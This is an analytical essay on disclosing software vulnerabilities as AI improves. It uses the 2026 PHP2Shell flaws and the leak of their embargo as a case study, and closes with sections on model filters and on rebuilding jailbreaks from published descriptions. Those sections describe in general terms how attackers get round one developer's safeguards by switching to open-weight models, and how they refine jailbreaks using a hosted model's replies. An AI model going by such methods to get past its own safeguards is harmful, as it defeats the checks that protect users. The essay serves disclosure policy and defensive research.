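Current models are much stronger than either of these two, so the percentages are best read as a minimum for similar flaws. They are a poor guide to other kinds because the study covered common web flaws, which an attacker can sometimes exploit with a line or two of typed input. The study also counted a proof of concept as a success even if it was far from a reliable exploit.

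### PHP2Shell before the leak

The argument got a public test in October 2026 with a much harder pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in how PHP handles memory and errors, and could let a stranger run code on a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one vulnerability to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing something else. The developers suspected that an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a way. Each possible fix had drawbacks, the security team could not agree on one, and the work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

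On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under a programme run by OpenAI. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported its underlying cause the same day.

This is good evidence that knowing the cause of a flaw is more useful than it used to be. In 2024 the people who knew PHP best understood the cause but had no exploit, and partly for that reason they treated the problem as less urgent. Two years later, outsiders needed less than two weeks to produce one. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, partly credits AI. But Calif's staff are specialists, and nobody has published an estimate of how long they would have taken without it.

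### How the secret got out

The repair took ten weeks. The foundation gave it to the largest web hosts and software distributors so that they could protect their users before the details became public. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how this arrangement failed in the last two days.

On October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif had mistakenly posted a video of its proof of concept working against several targets, and copies kept spreading after the company deleted it. The foundation said the video sped up other people's attempts to write exploits, though it checked several attempts that evening and found none that worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user who broke the embargo had not known of any restrictions.

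Early the next morning, the software distributor Chainguard released packages with the fix before PHP did. The foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not withstand scrutiny.

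Other evidence is more favorable to Lorenc. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, and Whittaker notes that Amazon also saw some exploitation before the embargo ended. Barnes could still be right about the particular reports Lorenc relied on. In any case, Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but also revealed the fix to attackers who could target everyone else.

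The PHP project moved its release up a day, to October 21. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By that afternoon, attackers had the advisory, the technical details, the patch, the source code and a video of a successful attack. They lacked only a finished exploit, which the distinction between describing and supplying is meant to keep from them.

### The attacks that followed

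By October 26, a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. No successful attack on a real organisation had yet been confirmed. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had withdrawn an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

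Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had been "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" for almost a week, meaning that it had spent heavily on AI models. He said firmly that no one was exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. Although this was an uncontrolled experiment, it is informative that a great many people with current models and nearly complete information had not publicly produced an exploit that worked everywhere.

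Some attackers needed much less than that. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on October 29 that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, had found a suspected Chinese campaign that broke into 24 firewalls, devices that guard a network's edge. Most of these attacks happened on October 23 and 24, two or three days after the patch. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) gives a slightly higher total.

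Dream's researchers concluded that the attackers had built their own exploit for that brand of firewall rather than copying a public one. If so, withholding exploit code did nothing to stop this group.

The researchers also called the campaign AI-assisted. They found Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, installed on the attackers' system, along with a hacking platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) adds that the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested a model had helped write them. This evidence makes it reasonable to think the attackers used AI somewhere, but it doesn't establish that a model wrote the exploit. Dream also used its own AI security product in the investigation, so it has some commercial interest in the subject.

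The damage from PHP2Shell stayed narrow, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 30 that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any site running WordPress, a publishing program. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

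### Why there was no mass attack

Whittaker had expected a wave of mass hacking and gives two main reasons why it didn't come. The embargo largely held, so the biggest hosts had time to patch, and the flaws were hard to exploit. An attack that worked on one server often had to be adapted for the next. Taking sites offline presumably also helped.

Restraint may also have played a part. SC Media UK cites reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had a working exploit and did not release it. The firm's chief executive said the exploit worked against ordinary servers in several common set-ups. If that is accurate, experts could turn the description into a reliable exploit within days, and by keeping it private, they left less skilled attackers without one. But Trail of Bits had already been auditing PHP, so it did not start from the public description alone.

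We can't tell how much that decision mattered, because nobody released the exploit to a comparable group of attackers. The case counts against the claim that, for every flaw, a description is now as useful to attackers as an exploit. Models may be able to turn an advisory about a simple web flaw into an attack with little help. But the work of turning the description of PHP2Shell into an exploit seems to have stopped most attackers for at least the first week, though not the best-prepared ones.

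The distinction is therefore weakening first where exploits are easiest to write. This makes a uniform rule about detail hard to defend, since the same paragraph of explanation could be nearly a complete attack on one product and only a starting point for another. Such a rule will also need frequent revision as models improve.

### Shorter or longer embargoes

AI gives researchers a reason to shorten embargoes. If several teams examine the same program with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and some of those teams will be hostile. The reports from Calif and OpenAI on the same day fit this pattern. The attempts on October 17 might fit it too, although Whittaker acknowledges that those attackers could have stolen the details instead of finding the flaws themselves.

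A shorter embargo would not have worked for PHP, because the patch would not have been ready. The repair took 71 days from Calif's report, even though it was the foundation's top priority and staff eventually worked through weekends. Under the 45-day policy that CERT/CC adopted in 2000, the flaw could have become public almost four weeks before the patch.

Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. A related PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches, but the project was still preparing the fix on November 19, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Later that day, PHP patched seven critical flaws, including an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A tighter deadline could easily have led to more such mistakes.

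AI also adds to the maintainers' workload. Between July 1 and the October release, PHP's security team published 15 flaws but also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Giving small open-source projects money and staff could shorten embargoes more safely than a stricter deadline would.

A longer embargo gives makers and large hosts more time, but a leak becomes more likely as more people hold the secret for longer. Suppose 50 organisations know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any week. The chance that it stays secret is about 37% over four weeks and about 8% over ten. The PHP embargo did better than that until its last few days, perhaps because most participants learned the details late or were unusually careful.

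AI companies that find flaws in other people's software still report them privately and wait before publishing details. OpenAI reported the PHP problem to the maintainers and sent them further ways of attacking it in September, more than a month before the patch. Anthropic's 30- and 45-day targets and the 30 days that Google's Project Zero allows for patching follow the same pattern.

A delay that begins after the patch protects users only if attackers can't work out the attack from the patch. That was already doubtful in 2025 for simple web flaws in open-source programs, because DeepSeek-R1 could write a working demonstration for a third of them from public material. The delay probably protects users better when the flaw is hard to exploit or the source code is secret.

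### Thinner advisories

The day before the October patches, PHP published an advisory with about as little detail as possible. Redmond (2026) quotes it in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. PHP told users to prepare for a release that would fix two critical flaws, and gave the release time and a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 for each flaw. It did not say what the flaws were or which versions had them, and it reserved the right to release early if the details leaked or attacks began.

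This was enough for administrators to have someone at work the next afternoon. It could not have replaced a proper advisory for long, because once the patch was out, anyone who could read the changed code could learn the details PHP had left out.

It is uncertain how much a vague advisory would hinder an attacker who gives the patch to a model. Zhao and colleagues supplied the description in every test, so their results can't show how often a model succeeds with the patch alone. Comparing success rates with and without the description would be easy, and would help determine whether vague wording is worth the trouble.

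Vagueness also hurts people who can't install the patch. PHP's maintainers no longer repair versions older than 8.2, and researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. The owners of those systems need to understand the cause of the vulnerability well enough to block attacks some other way or to decide that they must replace the machine. Scott Culp's 2001 comparison of patching to taking an aspirin applies only when a patch is available.

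### Publishing the code anyway

If AI can write exploits for attackers, it can also write them for defenders, who then have less need of published ones. This weakens the argument that exploits should be published in full because attackers can generate their own and withholding code hurts only defenders.

However, defenders and attackers don't have the same access to models that write exploits. An administrator with one server to check probably won't have verified access, while a criminal can use an open-weight model or lie to get access. A published test would help that administrator more than it would help a criminal who already had the means to write one.

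For ordinary PHP servers, checking the version number was usually a sufficient test and did not require publishing an exploit. The firewalls were harder to check because their owners may not know they contain PHP. For such devices, the best thing to publish would be, where possible, a harmless test that works without breaking in. The case for releasing something like the Trail of Bits exploit in the first week was much weaker, because it would have saved attackers the work of adapting their code to different servers.

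### Controlling the model

The remaining option is to leave publication alone and stop models from turning descriptions into exploits, as Anthropic's block on exploit development is meant to do. But such a block applies only to the developer's own models. In the 2025 tests, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4o when given only the description and beat it in every other condition. The attackers whom Dream investigated had set up models from two Chinese companies as well as Claude Code. If they were using whichever model would cooperate, stricter filters at one company would have done little more than inconvenience them.

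Filters can still give users time to patch when the strongest hosted model can exploit a flaw that open models can't. Open models trail by some months, so many users could install a patch before an unprotected model could exploit the flaw. Many systems might still be unpatched by then, since about half of the affected systems in Cyentia's study lacked the fix three months after its release. Filters give users no extra time when open models can already exploit the flaw.

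Controlling the model also harms defenders, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. It shifts some of the harm from people who read advisories to people who need a model's help to act on them.

### Rebuilding a jailbreak from a description

The same argument seems even stronger for jailbreaks, because models write ordinary language well and someone rebuilding a jailbreak doesn't need a copy of the target system. They can send an attempt to the hosted model and learn from the reply. In the tests on web flaws, this kind of feedback helped raise the better model's success rate from about half to nearly three quarters.

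Jailbreaks of hosted models, however, are easier to contain. One repair covers every user, and when a developer retrains a classifier on its own servers, attackers don't receive a patch to study, so they lack the information that raised the success rate on software flaws. Attackers who try repeatedly can also lose their accounts.

None of this protects an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

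The evidence on whether people can reconstruct a working exploit from a description is indirect. Gleave and Barton-Cooper's account of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, made by combining simple public techniques, suggests that a capable person can do a lot with general knowledge. It doesn't show how much a particular write-up would have helped, or whether an unskilled person could have done the same with a model's help. Anthropic's September report is weak evidence the other way, because it described no serious hacking with Fable 5 even though a rough account of Amazon's method had been public since June.

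No published study appears to have done for jailbreaks what Zhao and colleagues did for web flaws. Researchers could give separate groups the general type of a technique, an explanation of why it works, or the full text, and test each with and without a model's help. They would count how many people in each group got past a test model's safeguards. If people given only the general type did almost as well as those given the full text, redacting the prompt from a write-up would achieve very little, and researchers would have to withhold even the general idea until the developer had a fix.
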